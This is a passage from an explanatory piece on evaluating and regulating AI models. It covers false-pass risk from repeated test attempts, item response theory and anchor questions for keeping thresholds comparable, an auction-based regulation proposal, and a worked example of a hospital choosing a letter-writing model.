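Passing also becomes weaker evidence of quality. If a developer submits the 20 unfit variants and one good one that passes 90% of the time, about 1.0 unfit variants and 0.9 good ones pass on average, so a model that has passed is slightly more likely to be unfit than good.

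The 64% figure is too high if the variants are near copies and answer the same questions, because they will mostly pass or fail together. But when questions are reused, the developer also learns from each result which changes raise the score, and can gradually fit the model to the test. The calculation for independent attempts doesn't include this risk.

A second test on fresh questions greatly reduces the problem. An unfit variant passes both tests only 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of 20 passes both falls to about 5%. But a good model with a 90% chance of passing each test passes both only 81% of the time.

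If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the tester can raise the required score with each one. The first attempt gets a false-pass rate of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later attempt half the rate of the one before. The total chance of a false pass can then never exceed 5%, however often the developer tries. With 1,000 questions and a 90% standard, the required score would rise from about 91.9% on the first attempt to 92.8% on the fifth. This is unfair to a developer that has improved its model, so a regulator might allow a fresh start after a major change, though it would then have to decide which changes count as major.

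The same problem arises if a selector tests the models in ranked order until one passes. The selector should decide beforehand how many models to test at most.

### Keeping a threshold comparable when the test changes

New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Testers can link the two versions of the test by running old models on the new one or by keeping some questions, called anchor questions, in both.

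Item response theory, which educational testers developed, uses these links to put questions and models on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is:

**chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a question in place of the opponent, so this scale has no natural zero either. But the tester can keep the anchor questions' difficulties fixed from one version of the test to the next. An ability of 1.39 then means the same thing every year, so the tester can use it as the threshold.

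Suppose the old questions all have a difficulty of 0, so an ability of 1.39 corresponds to a score of 80%. If the new questions have a difficulty of 0.5, the scores change as follows.

| Model's ability | Score on the old questions | Score on the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 48% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 71% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 92% |

The tester should lower the threshold from 80% to 71% to keep the same standard. The weakest model loses 12 points and the strongest loses three, an uneven drop like the one on CIFAR-10.

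Truong and Koyejo also cover statistical models with more parameters. The two-parameter version lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones, and the three-parameter version also allows for guessing.

These methods are useful even within a single benchmark. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but Truong and Koyejo report that only 88.8% of the model-problem pairs have results. Older models attempted 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones attempted all of them. Newer models tend to be stronger, so averaging the results may make the latest problems look easier than they are.

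Zouhar and colleagues use a simpler formula for incomplete tables:

**score = quality of the model + difficulty of the question + noise**

In this formula, a higher "difficulty" means a higher score, so the term measures how easy the question is. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy set and 60% on a hard one, while model Y attempts only the easy set and scores 88%. Averaging only the available scores puts Y ahead, 88% to 75%. The formula fills in Y's missing score as 58%, because Y is two points behind X on the easy set. Y's average then falls to 73%, below X's 75%.

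Anchoring can set the threshold too low if the anchor questions leak. Suppose the old and new questions are equally hard, and the new models would answer 71% of either set if they had seen neither. If they saw the anchor questions in training and answer 80% of them, the new questions will appear half a unit harder. The tester will then lower the threshold from 80% to 71% and admit models below the original standard. Running old models on the new questions would help expose the mistake, because models that never saw the anchors would score about the same on both sets. A tester who has both kinds of link should therefore use one to check the other.

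Scores from a model judge also need a fixed reference point. When a tester replaces the judge, the new judge can regrade a sample of stored answers that the old one graded. Comparing the two sets of grades shows how much of a change in scores comes from the judge.

Anchors can't correct a fault that both versions share, or show that the original threshold was high enough. The simple formulas also assume that every question measures the same ability. If a new version has more questions about drug doses, and some models write well but often get doses wrong, a single scale can't describe the change for all models.

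### Rewarding developers that exceed the minimum

A fixed threshold gives developers no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a competition. A regulator would ban any model that falls below a minimum level of safety or another required quality, such as fairness. It would then pair the remaining models at random and reward the developer of the better model in each pair, perhaps with a tax credit or a faster review.

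The researchers treat this as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or not. A developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model comply, which it can't recover if the model loses. With only a minimum, a developer spends exactly what the minimum costs, or stays out if permission to release the model is worth less than that. With the premium, Bornstein and colleagues derive a Nash equilibrium in which every developer that takes part spends more:

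**spending = cost of the minimum + v × F(v) − area under F from 0 to v**

Here v is the premium's value to the developer, and F(v) is the share of developers that value it less. Suppose the minimum costs 0.5, and the premium is worth between 0 and 0.5 to each developer, with all values equally likely. The formula simplifies to 0.5 + v². A developer that values the premium at 0.3 spends 0.59 and beats 60% of its rivals. It gains 0.18 on average from the premium and spends 0.09 above the minimum, so its net gain is 0.09. If it spent as much as a developer that values the premium at 0.2 or 0.4, its net gain would fall to 0.08.

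The premium can also bring in developers that would otherwise stay out. If permission to release is worth only 0.45 to this developer, it would make a net loss under the minimum alone, but the expected 0.09 from the premium makes taking part worthwhile.

In calculations with two assumed distributions of developers' values, the auction raised participation by up to 15% and spending by up to 20%, compared with a minimum standard alone. A later version, *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same percentages. Both abstracts call the 20% a rise in compliance rates, but the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market* more accurately calls it a rise in spending on compliance. If each further improvement in safety costs more than the last, a 20% rise in spending improves safety by less than 20%.

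The comparison also favours the auction because the regulator pays a premium only under that rule. Some of the extra participation may come from the larger reward. A fairer test would give the same total amount to every developer that meets the minimum, and then measure how much the competition adds. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the worked formulas count as possible rivals all developers for whom permission and premium together are worth more than the cost of the minimum, but some of these would lose money by taking part and would stay out.

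The theory assumes that developers and the regulator test on the same kind of data, that more compliance always costs more, and that each level costs the same for everyone. Bornstein and colleagues support the second assumption with an experiment on software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. As they raised the minority group's share of the training images from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence for one kind of fairness, but weak evidence about the cost of preventing a model from helping with cyberattacks.

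The theoretical model also leaves out errors in the scores. With noisy scores, some AI models below the minimum would pass, and some premiums would go to the worse model in a pair. Even without noise, random pairing makes payment depend partly on luck, since the second-best model earns no premium if it is paired with the best. The researchers suggest repeating the pairing many times, or paying each developer according to the share of other models its model beats, so that the median model earns half the premium.

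In a version with repeated auctions, developers may resubmit improved models and win further premiums. Losing carries no penalty, so a developer gains by entering a half-finished model if it has any chance of winning. If the tests are noisy, this would bring back the problem of repeated attempts. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that the regulator could limit the number of submissions or auctions. Like other tournaments, a premium for beating rivals also discourages developers from sharing useful safety methods, because sharing makes their own victory less likely.

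### A complete selection

A hospital can combine screening, ranking and retesting without an auction. Suppose it has corrected its checklist and is choosing among eight models. It still requires at least 90% of a model's letters to be correct. Before testing, it decides to ignore differences of less than one point between models and to give at most two models a final test. It also decides that doctors will keep writing the letters if both fail.

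The hospital first gives each model the same 200 records and excludes any that scores below 86%. The cut-off is below 90% because this step only has to remove clearly weak models. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% has about a 3% chance of being excluded. The five remaining models then write letters for the same 1,000 new records.

| Model | Screening (200 records) | Ranking (1,000 records) |
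|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| 6 | 84.0% | – |
| 7 | 79.0% | – |
| 8 | 71.5% | – |

Model 2 leads model 1 by 0.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of that gap is about 0.75 points, so the order of the two is uncertain. Model 3 is 2.3 points behind model 2, nearly three standard errors. The hospital treats models 1 and 2 as equally good and chooses model 1 because it costs half as much.

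Model 1's 93.6% may overstate its accuracy, so the hospital tests it on another 1,000 records that no model has seen. To keep the total risk of a false pass across two possible attempts to 5%, the hospital allows a 2.5% risk for each, which requires a score of 91.9%. An average can hide a rare but dangerous mistake, so the hospital adds 370 records of patients with drug allergies and requires the model to include every allergy. A model that omits 1% of allergies would pass this part only about 2.4% of the time, but even one that omits one in 1,000 would fail about 31% of the time.

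Model 1 scores 92.9%, a little lower than before, and omits no allergies, so the hospital accepts it. The selection has taken 7,970 letters, compared with the 20,560 it would have taken to put all eight models through every step.

If model 1 had scored 91.5%, it would have failed, even though that is above 90%. Model 2 would then have had its one test, on another set of fresh records.
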